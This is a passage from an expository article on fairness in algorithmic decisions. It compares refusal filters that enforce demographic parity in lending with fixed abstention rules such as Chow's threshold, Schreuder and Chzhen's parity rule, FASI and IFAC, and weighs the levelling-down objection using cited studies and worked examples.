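As an alternative to a moving window, the operator can make old answers fade. Before adding each new answer for a group, the filter multiplies that group's counts by a number such as 0.999. The total then levels off at 1,000, and the latest answers weigh the most. For the lender whose model update raised group A's approval rate from 50% to 70%, refusals would begin after about 690 decisions, compared with 10,000 for counts that never reset and 500 for a window of 1,000. Fading doesn't require a list of past decisions. It also shrinks approvals and denials in proportion, which leaves the group's rate unchanged until the new answer is added, so fading alone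 can't push the gap past the margin. The cold start needs a separate, unfaded count, because with a factor of 0.98 the faded total never quite reaches 50, and a filter with an M of 50 would never leave the cold start.

Besides causing repeated cold starts, resetting the counts every quarter can miss unfairness over longer periods. Cano and colleagues show that periods that are each fair can add up to an unfair total. Suppose one applicant from group A and 99 from group B apply in the first quarter, and the lender denies them all. In the second quarter, 99 apply from group A and one from group B, and the lender approves them all. The gap in approval rates is zero in both quarters, but over the half-year the lender has approved 99% of group A and 1% of group B.

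Such extreme cases are probably rare. Cano and colleagues tested a method that treated each period separately, using four standard datasets and periods of 50 decisions. It met the demographic parity limit on the running total in 96% of cases, although the condition that would have guaranteed this never held. They also describe a safer alternative that keeps each group's approval rate within a fixed band in every period. If both groups' rates stay between 45% and 55% each quarter, they stay there over the year too, and the gap can't exceed 10 points. But the lender then has to keep its overall approval rate in that band, even in a year when far fewer applicants can repay.

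### Identical people, different results

The order of arrival can change whether the filter releases an answer. Suppose 11 more applicants arrive in the example with 50 answers per group. The model approves one and denies five in group A, and approves all five in group B. The filter refuses the query for the approved applicant from group A if that person comes first, but releases the approval if they come last.

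In *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, Gupta and Kamble (2018) distinguish two ways to require similar treatment for similar people when decisions are made over time. "Fairness-across-time" requires it regardless of the order in which people arrive. The weaker "fairness-in-hindsight" requires only that each person be treated at least as well as similar people who came earlier, so a bank could become more generous over time but not stricter.

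The filter violates both rules, because refusing someone identical to an earlier, approved applicant treats the later one worse (assuming that getting no answer is worse than being approved). Gupta and Kamble argue that an organisation that breaks even the weaker rule is highly exposed to claims of demonstrable discrimination, because the later applicant can point to the earlier one.

No adjustment to the filter can fully satisfy fairness-in-hindsight while keeping the margin. The filter releases every approval during the cold start. Under fairness-in-hindsight, anyone similar to a person approved in that period would later be entitled to an approval too, and the filter could no longer refuse them when the gap widened.

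Random refusals can reduce the role of timing. The enforcers in *Energy Shields for Fairness* intervene with a probability that rises with the disparity, instead of switching fully on or off. A refusal filter could treat decisions that widen the gap the same way, refusing none of them at a gap of zero, 25% at 5 points and all of them at 10. Two identical applicants who arrive close together would then face nearly the same chance of refusal, though one might still get an answer and the other not. This is an improvement for those who judge equal treatment by probabilities, as the original definition of individual fairness does, but a refused applicant may be less convinced.

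Gradual intervention also tends to affect more people. In tests on three standard datasets, the random method changed about 25 of 500 decisions on average and ended with a disparity of 2.6 points. A method that stayed near the limit changed about 6 and ended at 7.2 points. Both methods replaced decisions instead of withholding them, so the numbers may not apply to refusals, but the pattern probably holds.

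If applicants can wait, the lender could instead collect a day's queries and choose by lottery among those whose release would widen the gap. The order of arrival within the day would then no longer matter, although the day of arrival still would. A rule fixed in advance removes all dependence on earlier applicants, so no one can deliberately use up the margin before a rival applies.

### Simultaneous queries and exact ties

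A filter that handles several queries at once can exceed the margin even if each check is correct. Suppose group A has 30 approvals out of 55, group B has 25 out of 55, and two more approvals for group A arrive together. Each passes with a tentative disparity of 0.099, but releasing both raises the disparity to 0.107. The program therefore has to check and update the table as a single step, which databases support through transactions.

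Exact ties cause a smaller problem. The definition of Yaghini and colleagues allows a disparity of at most γ, but their code requires it to be less than γ. If γ is 0.1, a tentative gap of exactly 10 points satisfies the definition but fails the test. Rounding makes the result even less predictable. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.6 − 0.5 comes out slightly below 0.1 and 0.4 − 0.3 slightly above, so the same 10-point gap can pass or fail. Multiplying out the fractions and comparing whole numbers avoids the rounding error.

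### Missing and wrong group labels

The operator may not know an applicant's group. *SF-PATE* (2023), which presents a related method for fair and private training, notes that legal and ethical requirements can make group attributes unavailable. Even where collecting them is lawful, some applicants will leave the question blank.

No simple way of handling applicants who leave the group question blank works well. If the filter answers them without counting them, the limit doesn't cover their decisions, and anyone who expects a refusal has a reason to withhold their group. If it refuses them, it penalises people for protecting their privacy. Counting them as a separate group limits how differently the lender treats them, but it could still hide a gap between the real groups, for instance if the people who leave the question blank in one group are mostly those the model denies.

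The operator could instead predict the missing attribute with a separate model. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* describes using such a model to enforce demographic parity without the sensitive attribute at prediction time. The method depends on accurate estimates, and a filter would too.

Wrong labels, whether from a predictor or from data entry, make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose two equally large groups have approval rates of 60% and 40%, and the records put a random 10% of each group in the other one. The 20-point gap would appear as 16 points. The filter increases this error because it acts on the recorded labels. If it refuses approvals in group A and denials in group B at the same rate until the recorded gap is 10 points, the true gap among the people who got an answer is still about 15 points. To reduce the true gap to 10 points,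 the lender would need to set γ to about 0.03. It can calculate that value only if it knows how often the labels are wrong, which it could estimate by asking a sample of applicants to confirm their group.

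## Predicting how many queries are refused, and whose

While group A is ahead, a filter with two groups and two outcomes refuses only group A approvals and group B denials, provided M is large enough to prevent locking, as in the example with M = 50. In this case, group A applicants whom the model denies and group B applicants whom it approves always receive the model's loan decision.

### A formula for two equal groups

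Yaghini and colleagues give no formula for the share of queries their filter refuses. The one below is a new calculation for a simple case, not a published result. It assumes that:

- the two groups send equal numbers of queries, in random order;
- the model's approval rates stay constant at (1 + G)/2 for group A and (1 − G)/2 for group B, so that G is the gap without a filter and the rates lie equally far from 50%;
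- G is larger than γ;
- the counts never reset, and refused people don't apply again.

In the long run, the gap among the released decisions settles just below γ. The filter releases all of group A's denials, which make up a share (1 − G)/2 of that group's queries, and some of its approvals, which make up a share a. Group B is the mirror image, with all of its approvals released and a share a of denials. The gap in approval rates among the people who got an answer is then

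(a − (1 − G)/2) / (a + (1 − G)/2) = γ

Solving for a gives (1 − G)/2 × (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). Coverage is a plus (1 − G)/2, which comes to (1 − G)/(1 − γ), and the rest of the queries get no answer:

share refused = (G − γ) / (1 − γ)

For approval rates of 60% and 40%, G is 0.20:

| Margin | Share of all queries refused | Share of group A's approvals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| 0.05 | 15.8% | 26.3% |
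| Close to 0 | 20% | 33.3% |

The last row is a limit, because a filter with a margin of exactly zero eventually stops answering queries. In this range, tightening the margin by one point reduces coverage by a little under one point.

### When the groups or the rates are uneven

The formula's symmetry matters because one answer moves a small group's approval rate further than a large group's. When the disparity is just under the margin, the filter may therefore release a decision for the large group but refuse one for the small group. If nine times as many people apply from group A as from group B, with the same 60% and 40% approval rates, the filter will refuse a larger fraction of group B's denials than of group A's approvals.

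The total number of refusals depends heavily on how they are split between the groups. If all the refusals were in group B, the filter could meet a 10-point margin by refusing a fifth of that group, or 2% of all applicants. If they were all in group A, it would have to refuse a fifth of that group, or 18% of all applicants. An operator who knows only the gap and the margin can't tell where between 2% and 18% the overall refusal rate will be.

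Uneven approval rates have a similar effect. When approvals are rare, one more approval changes a group's rate much more than one more denial does. If the answered rates are 20% in group A and 10% in group B, with equally many answers in each, an approval in group A widens the gap eight times as much as a denial in group B. The filter therefore refuses the rarer outcome more readily. For two equal groups with model approval rates of 30% and 10%, the filter could meet a 10-point margin by refusing from 6% of applicants, if all are group A applicants the model would approve, to 25%, if all are group B applicants it would deny. The filter tends towards the first option, which answers more queries but withholds more loans.

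### Answered rates and asked rates

Suppose 900 people apply from each group, and the model approves 540 in group A and 360 in group B. With a 10-point margin, the formula predicts 100 refusals in each group. Group A then has 440 approvals out of 800 answers, or 55%. Group B still has all 360 of its approvals, now out of 800 answers, or 45%.

Group B's answered rate has risen from 40% to 45% only because 100 people who would have been counted as denials are no longer counted. The lender has not approved any more people in the group, so the group's approval rate among everyone who asked is still 40%.

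Other sets of refusals would meet the same margin:

| Refusals | Answered rates (A and B) | Asked rates (A and B) | Approvals withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 denials in group B | 60% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 0 |
| 100 approvals in group A, 100 denials in group B | 55% and 45% | 48.9% and 40% | 100 |
| 180 approvals in group A | 50% and 40% | 40% and 40% | 180 |

In the first row, the filter refuses one in five members of group B, all of whom the model would have denied. The lender makes the same loans to the same people as before, but the gap recorded among answered queries halves to 10 points. In the last row, the gap among answered queries is also 10 points, but the gap among everyone who asked disappears because group A loses a third of its approvals.

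An operator therefore can't judge the filter by its answered rates alone. It should log each refusal along with the decision the model would have given, and calculate asked rates from everyone who applied. (This treats a refusal as no approval, which is right only until someone else decides the case.)

The same caution applies to other methods that withhold decisions. The classifier in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* can withhold suspect negative predictions for groups at risk of discrimination and suspect positive ones for a favoured group, such as white men. On US income data, the gap in false negative rates between groups was 0.2 with this classifier and 0.4 with one that abstained only when uncertain. Both figures cover only the cases that got an answer, so some of the improvement may come from removing bad predictions from the calculation, as with group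 B's denials. The paper calls equal error rates only a first step and puts more weight on having people review the withheld cases.

### The pattern in the published test

The 2,000 artificial queries that Yaghini and colleagues used to compare disparity formulas offer a rough check. Before filtering, class 1 went to 47% of group 0, 39% of group 1 and 36% of group 2. If class 1 were an approval, group 0 would be the favoured group and group 2 the least favoured. The filter should then mostly refuse class 1 in group 0 and class 0 in group 2. These are the shares it refused under each formula, calculated from the published counts:

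| Group and class | Queries | Any two groups | Group and whole population | Group and everyone outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, class 1 | 287 | 33% | 18% | 24% |
| Group 0, class 0 | 324 | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Group 1, class 1 | 274 | 22% | 1% | 11% |
| Group 1, class 0 | 420 | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| Group 2, class 1 | 250 | 13% | 1% | 8% |
| Group 2, class 0 | 445 | 19% | 19% | 23% |

When the filter compared any two groups, it cut group 0's class 1 queries by one third, from 287 to 191, but cut that group's class 0 queries only from 324 to 315. The pattern is clearest in the comparison with the whole population, where 137 of the 168 refusals fell in the two expected cells.

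The filter also refused queries in the other cells, so the two-group pattern holds only roughly. Group 1 lies between the other groups, and the filter refused queries of both classes from it. With a margin as tight as the one this test probably used, chance can easily change which group is ahead. The "any two groups" formula also uses absolute values, so a filter using it can refuse a decision that narrows the gap if the gap would still be too wide afterwards.

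With G at 0.11 and γ at 0.01, the formula for two equal groups gives a refusal rate of 10%, but the filter refused 17% of queries under the "any two groups" measure. With a third group, the filter has more gaps to keep under the bound, and the formula doesn't count refusals caused by chance. An operator with several groups would get a better estimate by replaying past decisions through the filter than by using the formula.

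Under this measure, coverage was 83% in each of the three groups, but the filter refused a third of one group's class 1 queries and an eighth of another's. A report that gave only coverage by group would hide this difference.

### The levelling-down objection

In the lender's example, 100 people in group A lose an approval and nobody in group B gains one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this kind of result levelling down, which means making a system more equal by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-off group down to the level of the worse-off. They criticise the whole field of fair machine learning, where many methods minimise a gap without regard to how it closes. Demographic parity allows levelling down because any equal approval rates satisfy it, even rates of zero.

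The objection is especially serious for a refusal filter, because the filter can't approve anyone the model denied. No group's asked rate can rise, so any narrowing of the asked gap must come from withholding approvals in the favoured group. Other methods can help the disadvantaged group. In the experiments in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), existing methods produced large increases in that group's selection rate in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks and large decreases in the privileged group's rate in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, depending on the method.

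Meta's advertising system provides a real case of levelling down under a disparity limit. A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta to keep the race and gender mix of the people shown a housing ad close to the mix of those eligible to see it. To test the result, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads with the same budget. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the fairness system on. (None of the ads was really for housing.)

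Meta's system met the settlement's requirement. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the mismatch was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But across all 36 pairs, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average when the system was on. In four of six pairs that used an ad for a hair product, the ads reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. Six pairs is a small sample, and Meta's system adjusts bids instead of refusing decisions. Still, the system could meet its limit while reaching fewer people in both groups, because the settlement didn't require total reach to stay the same. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss resulted from Meta's design and was not an unavoidable effect of the limit.

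An overall accuracy check can catch some levelling down. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested a method that sets separate decision thresholds for each group to equalise error rates. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. An auditor who rejected any method that lowered accuracy by more than one point would have ruled out about 98% of the cases in which this method narrowed a gap. The same auditor could miss the harm done by a refusal filter, because the answers the filter releases can be as accurate as before.

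### Replies to the objection

Refusing queries may benefit some people in group B. The 100 who got no answer would otherwise have been denied, and some of them may prefer getting no answer to having a denial on their record. If someone reviews their cases, a few may get loans. These benefits depend entirely on what happens after a refusal, and they don't help the people in group A who lost an approval.

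Another reply comes from political philosophy, where the levelling-down objection began as an argument against egalitarianism. The objection rests partly on the idea that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, challenges that idea. If he is right, a more equal result can be better in one respect even when no individual benefits. An egalitarian can add that equality is only one value among several, and that the losses may outweigh it. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) calls this the standard reply to the charge that egalitarians must sometimes recommend levelling down, and argues that it is inadequate.

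O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that how far equality should apply depends on the ways in which inequality can be bad. If a lender's gap in approvals is bad because it marks group B as inferior, or lets group A outbid group B for houses, then narrowing it could help group B without any new loans. If it is bad because people in group B go without loans they could repay, withholding loans from group A doesn't help them. The reply also works only if the asked gap narrows. When the filter refuses only group B queries that would have been denied, nobody loses an approval, but the inequality in loans is as large as before.

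A more modest defence treats parity as a warning sign. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) suggests using group criteria to check for structural injustice, not as a complete theory of just distribution. On this view, frequent refusals indicate that something upstream needs fixing. That seems a good reason to measure the gap, but the operator can do that without withholding anyone's decision. Refusals are easier to defend as a temporary measure while the operator repairs the model.

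Scarcity can also justify some losses. If a lender has money for only 900 loans, it can't approve more people in group B without approving fewer in group A. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses that limited resources make inevitable from those the fairness method adds. The loss in the lender's example comes from the fairness method, because the model would have made 900 loans and the filter releases only 800, leaving money for 100 loans unused.

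Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose that designers set a minimum acceptable rate for each group instead of only limiting the gap between groups. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, can adjust each group's decision threshold until, for example, the model finds at least 70% of the positive cases in every group. Designers can also combine minimum rates with a limit on the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that requiring both parity and a suitable baseline for each group makes it impossible to level down the better-off group.

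A refusal filter could enforce a minimum asked rate for group A, but it has no way to raise group B's. Suppose the lender requires that group A's asked rate stay at 55% or above. The filter may then withhold only 45 of group A's 540 approvals, and has to refuse 149 denials in group B to stay within the 10-point margin. If the lender also wants group B's asked rate to reach 45%, it would need to retrain the model, override some of its denials or have people review them.

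This is the strongest part of the objection. The philosophical replies show at most that a smaller gap is worth something, and a lender would still have to explain why it is worth 100 loans. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that researchers in the field generally don't measure or report what this explanation would require.

### What the operator should report

For two groups and two outcomes, eight counts are enough to calculate every rate in the lender's example: the number of released and withheld decisions for each group and each outcome the model produced. An operator should publish at least the following from them:

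- **Coverage by group and outcome together.** Separate totals can hide the pattern, as the 83% coverage in all three groups of the published test did. So can the overall figure: if group B makes up a tenth of applicants, refusing one in five of them still leaves coverage at 98%.
- **Answered and asked rates for each group**, next to the model's rates without the filter. A reader can then see whether the gap narrowed because more people in one group got approvals, fewer in the other did, or some denials dropped out of the count.
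- **Coverage over time, with the cold start shown separately.** In the earlier example with a cold start of 500 answers per group, the filter refuses nobody in the first 1,000 queries and then about 138 of the next 230. The average over the whole stretch is 11%, but an applicant who arrived just after the cold start had a 60% chance of getting no answer.
- **People as well as queries.** Meta's settlement counted how often an ad appeared, not how many people saw it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. If applicants can apply repeatedly, a lender that counts only queries could make a similar mistake.

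The operator should also show how much these figures vary by chance. Tomar found that rerunning an audit with all the group labels and a new random seed changed its recommended method in 53.8% of comparisons, while hiding some of the labels changed it in 37.3%. For a filter, the equivalent test is to replay the same queries many times in shuffled order. If a group's coverage ranges from 80% to 90% across the replays, a five-point difference between groups in the published figures may mean very little.

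## Fixing the refusal rule in advance from data

With running counts, whether an applicant gets an answer depends partly on who applied earlier. An operator can avoid this by using a sample of past cases to set a rule before launch for which predictions to withhold, then applying that rule to everyone. In most versions, the operator also chooses in advance what share of queries to withhold.

The simplest fixed rule is Chow's confidence threshold. Used alone, it can make the gaps between groups wider.

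### How a confidence threshold can widen gaps

Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant by their probability of repaying and approves anyone who scores above 0.5. The applicants fall into two groups of equal size. Group A's scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and group B's from 0 to 0.8. The model approves 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B, a gap of 25 points.

The lender now refuses to answer the 20% of applicants whose scores are closest to 0.5, those between 0.42 and 0.58. Coverage is equal, at 80% in both groups, but each group loses as many approvals as denials, which makes an already uneven split more uneven. Among answered applicants, group A's approval rate rises to 65.6% and group B's falls to 34.4%, so the gap grows to 31 points.

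The main experimental evidence concerns accuracy rather than approval rates. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used five datasets of images and text, each containing a misleading clue. In one set of 156,848 chest X-rays, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with chest tubes, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may still be undiagnosed. The researchers formed a group for every combination of correct answer and clue, and trained ordinary models without giving them the group labels. They then raised the confidence threshold and measured each group's accuracy on the cases the models still answered.

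Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy often didn't benefit. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, this group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose, so the model was more often wrong about these people when it was more confident. On three datasets, the group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

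To check whether the threshold was responsible, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its refusals without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst-off group.

Jones and colleagues' explanation uses a signed confidence, which is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the model refuses every case whose signed confidence is between −1 and 1. Suppose these values form a bell curve in each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in the first group and −0.25 in the second. Without a threshold, the model is correct on about 84% of cases in the first group and 40% in the second. With a threshold of 1, it is correct on about 96% and 32% of the cases it answers. Jones and colleagues prove that for curves like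 these, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below.

Retraining the models to close the accuracy gap before applying the threshold largely solved the problem. The retraining used group DRO, a method that minimises the error on whichever group is doing worst. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy in the worst-off group too, at about the same rate as in the imaginary model. Group DRO needs group labels during training, though not afterwards.

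Later work confirms that a confidence threshold can treat groups unevenly, but the effect varies. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied three models that classify photographs by comparing them with text descriptions. They set a single threshold meant to let the models answer 80% of cases. On Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds, the group answered least often had coverage 13 to 22 points below the average. Calculating confidence differently reduced this shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised overall error by about 2 points. On a second dataset, NICO++, the same change made little difference to one model's shortfall and raised error in the worst-off group by 5 to 7 points for all three models.

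Sahoo and colleagues also prove that coverage is equal at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. An operator could meet this condition by adding enough random noise to make the score useless, so the researchers compare each alternative score with a noisy version of the original. On NICO++, the alternative was no better than the noisy version for one of the three models. The groups are photographic backgrounds, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about lending.

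*FairlyUncertain* compares abstaining with adjusting decision thresholds by group, using US income data. The abstaining method with the fewest errors answered 83% of cases and cut the error rate from 22% to 18%. The gap in positive predictions between demographic groups was 19 points, compared with 18 when the model answered every case. Adjusting the thresholds reduced the gap to about 3 points, with no refusals and an error rate of 23%.

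Small groups may face a further disadvantage. O'Neill and Costello (2026) argue in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* that a threshold refuses these groups most often because a model has less evidence about them and so is less confident. They sorted the people in Adult, a US census dataset, into sets with identical recorded characteristics. Among non-white people, 37% were in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

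O'Neill and Costello's own classifier uses data on larger, similar groups to decide these cases. It abstains when the evidence is strong enough to rule out both answers. If exactly 50 of 100 identical applicants repaid, for example, approving them all and denying them all would each be wrong half the time. On three standard datasets, the classifier was more accurate than the comparison models, counting only the subgroups it answered. The method requires predictions to agree with the data rather than to satisfy parity, so it can repeat past discrimination recorded in the data.

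### Setting the share refused and equalising the answers

Schreuder and Chzhen's method makes parity part of the rule. If αₛ is the share of group s that the operator has chosen to answer, the method minimises

P(wrong answer, given an answer)

subject to two conditions for every group:

P(answer, given group s) = αₛ

P(positive, given group s and an answer) = P(positive, given an answer)

The first condition fixes coverage, and the second is demographic parity among the people answered. Schreuder and Chzhen prove that the best rule gives each group its own cutoff tₛ and refuses anyone whose score is within a distance wₛ of it. People above this band get a positive decision, and people below it get a negative one. Chow's rule has the same form, but with a single band centred on 0.5.

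For the lender's two groups, the best cutoffs are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. If the model's scores are accurate probabilities, the results are:

| Rule | Refused | Wrong answers | Answered rates (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0% | 28.8% | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Confidence threshold | 20% | 24.4% | 65.6% and 34.4% |
| Parity | 0% | 30.0% | 50% and 50% |
| Parity | 6.25% | 28.8% | 50% and 50% |
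| Parity | 20% | 26.0% | 50% and 50% |

Enforcing parity without refusals lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Refusing 6.25% of applicants recovers that point, because the refused cases are the ones the rule is most likely to get wrong. Schreuder and Chzhen describe this as bypassing the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in exchange for refusals. But refusing difficult cases would also improve accuracy without parity. With 20% refused, a plain confidence threshold gets 24.4% of its answers wrong and the parity rule gets 26.0% wrong, so parity still lowers accuracy, and the lender is using refusals to offset the loss.

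At a 20% refusal rate, the parity rule refuses group A applicants who score between 0.52 and 0.68, all of whom the model would approve. In group B, it refuses those who score between 0.32 and 0.48, all of whom the model would deny. A filter with running counts refuses the same kinds of applicants, but its choice depends on when they apply, while the fixed rule chooses them by score.

The fixed rule also reverses a few decisions. It denies group A applicants who score between 0.50 and 0.52, whom the model would approve, and approves group B applicants who score between 0.48 and 0.50, whom the model would deny. These applicants make up 2.5% of each group. If the lender refused 25% of applicants instead, the refusal bands would reach 0.50 and no decisions would be reversed. This matches the formula for two equal groups, which gives a refusal rate of 25% when the model's gap is 25 points and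 the filter's margin is close to zero.

Because the rule answers the same share of queries from each group, the asked rates are also equal. With 20% of queries refused, both are 40%. Group B's rate has risen by 2.5 points and group A's has fallen by 22.5, so the gap has narrowed mostly through levelling down.

The share of queries answered doesn't have to be the same for every group. Schreuder and Chzhen suggest answering a smaller share of a disadvantaged group's queries so that people review more of its cases. If the lender answered 90% of group A and 70% of group B, and half of the answers in each group were approvals, it would approve 45% of all group A applicants and 35% of all group B applicants before any review. Reviewers would then have to approve enough of the unanswered applicants in group B to close the 10-point gap. An operator could also misuse unequal shares to withhold answers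 from a group it doesn't want to serve.

### Learning the cutoffs without knowing who repaid

In practice, the lender has a trained model and a sample of applications that the model has not seen. The method works in three steps:

1. It scores everyone in the sample and adds a tiny amount of random noise to each score.
2. It solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find two numbers for each group. Together these determine the cutoff and the width of the refusal band.
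3. It applies the resulting rule to new applicants.

Each person in the sample adds one variable and two constraints to the program, so a sample of 10,000 people in two groups gives 10,004 variables and 20,000 constraints. Ordinary software solves this in a tiny fraction of the time it takes to train the model. The noise breaks ties between people with identical scores. A random forest produces many such ties, and without the noise it missed the chosen refusal rate even on a large dataset.

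The second step doesn't use true outcomes, because coverage and approval rates depend only on scores and groups. A lender can therefore include people it denied in the past, even though it will never know whether they would have repaid. It can also collect extra applications from a small group to make the estimates more reliable.

Schreuder and Chzhen prove that the conditions nearly hold for any starting model, however bad, if the sample is large enough. Their bound uses the quantity

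u = √(ln(4K/δ) / n) + 2/n

where K is the number of groups, n is the sample size in each group, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If all groups have the same sample size and the same share answered, α, each group's answered rate is within 12u/α of the overall rate.

This is a loose bound. For two groups with 10,000 people each, 80% coverage and a 5% chance of failure, it guarantees only that each group's rate is within 34 points of the overall rate. Guaranteeing 5 points would take about 460,000 people per group. The corresponding bound on coverage is much tighter, at 2.4 points for 10,000 people. Because the bound on rates has to cover every possible model and population, real gaps should usually be far smaller. But a lender couldn't use the bound to promise a regulator a 5-point margin, and would do better to measure the gap on a separate sample.

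Accuracy has a separate guarantee, which does depend on the quality of the model's scores. If the scores are poor estimates of the true probabilities, the rule can satisfy both conditions and still give many wrong answers.

Schreuder and Chzhen ran experiments on the Adult dataset, with about 48,000 people, and German Credit, with 1,000 borrowers, using sex as the sensitive attribute in both. They trained the model on 60% of each dataset, fitted the refusal rule on another 20% without using outcomes, and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times. They tried refusal rates from 1% to 20%, always equal for men and women. On Adult, the method equalised men's and women's positive rates, and at fairly low refusal rates it matched and then exceeded the original model's accuracy in both groups. On German Credit, refusing 1% was enough to keep the original accuracy and substantially narrow the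 gap. The German Credit results varied more between runs, and with only 200 people to fit the rule, the theoretical bound is above 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

### Limiting the error rate in each group

An operator can also limit the error rate and let the data determine how many people to refuse. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (Rava, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduces fairness-adjusted selective inference (FASI), which limits the false selection rate, the expected share of wrong decisions among the people placed in a class. If the class is "will reoffend" and the limit is 25%, at most about a quarter of the people flagged in each group should turn out not to reoffend. Anyone FASI can't place in a class within the limit gets an "indecision".

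Applying a single refusal rule to everyone can produce unequal error rates when outcomes differ between groups. Rava and colleagues simulated mortgage applicants, where half of the men defaulted and the share of women who defaulted varied from 15% to 85%. A shared rule kept the overall error rate at 10%, but the gap between men's and women's error rates grew as their default rates diverged. Removing gender from the model's inputs widened the gap.

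FASI splits past cases with known outcomes into a training set and a calibration set. After training the model, it gives each new person an R-value, which estimates the error rate that would result from selecting everyone in that person's group with a score at least as high:

R = [(wrongly selected people in the calibration set + 1) / (calibration set size + 1)] / (share of new cases selected)

All of these figures cover only the person's own group. Suppose the calibration set contains 999 people from group A, of whom 49 scored at least as high as the new person but did not reoffend. The numerator is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 5%. If 100 of 500 new people in group A scored at least as high, the denominator is 20%, and R is 5%/20%, or 25%. FASI would flag this person at a limit of 25% but not at 20%. A further step uses a lower R-value if selecting more people would give a lower estimated error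 rate. FASI also calculates an R-value for the class "will not reoffend" and returns an indecision if neither R-value is within its limit.

The guarantee holds for any model, provided the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A poor model leaves more people undecided but doesn't break the limit. The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so the error rate in any one batch can exceed the limit. The standard version multiplies the limit by a factor that is usually very close to 1. A more cautious version removes this factor and leaves more people undecided.

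Rava and colleagues tested FASI on 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 56% of the Black defendants and 41% of the others reoffended. They split the data at random 1,000 times and tried target error rates from 15% to 30%. With a shared rule, the error rate among people flagged as likely to reoffend was always below the target for Black defendants and above it for everyone else. FASI kept both groups at or below the target, with almost the same share of indecisions as the shared rule. On census data for 32,561 people, a shared rule missed the target for women, while FASI met it for both sexes with slightly more indecisions at some targets.

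FASI doesn't limit the gap in approval rates, so a lender could meet its error limits while approving far fewer people in one group. It also doesn't equalise how often it declines to decide, so a group with more borderline cases may get more indecisions. The calibration set needs true outcomes, which a lender knows mainly for people it approved, and they aren't exchangeable with all applicants.

### Refusing a prediction because it looks unfair

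*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* describes the Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier (IFAC), which uses two checks to judge whether an individual prediction looks unfair and gives its reasons. The first check finds subgroups whose predictions depend heavily on a sensitive attribute. In one example, a model predicts a low income for 90% of women in their sixties who work in sales, but for only 40% of men of the same age and occupation. If a person belongs to such a subgroup, the second check compares the most similar people inside and outside the favoured group. The prediction counts as unfair if many more of those in the favoured group had a good outcome.

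What happens next depends on the model's confidence:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks fair** | Keep the prediction | Refuse |
| **Looks unfair** | Refuse | Reverse the prediction |

The operator chooses the coverage and how many of the refusals to reserve for unfair predictions. IFAC sets the confidence thresholds from a validation sample. If there are more unfair predictions than the operator allows it to refuse, IFAC reverses the least confident of them.

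The experiments set coverage to 80% and used two US datasets, one on income and one on criminal defendants in Wisconsin. The figures below are the difference, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of favourable predictions among the people answered:

| Dataset and model | No refusals | Refusing only when uncertain | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 34 | 38 | 27 |
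| Income, neural network | 34 | 37 | 27 |
| Income, XGBoost | 34 | 38 | 27 |
| Wisconsin, random forest | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Wisconsin, neural network | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Wisconsin, XGBoost | 16 | 18 | 18 |

Refusing uncertain cases widened the gap in five of the six tests, which supports the concern about confidence thresholds. The effect on errors could be much larger. On the income data, an XGBoost model wrongly predicted a low income for 62% of high-earning Black women when it answered everyone. When it refused uncertain cases, it made this error for 80% of the high-earning Black women it still answered. For white men, the same error fell from 29% to 20%.

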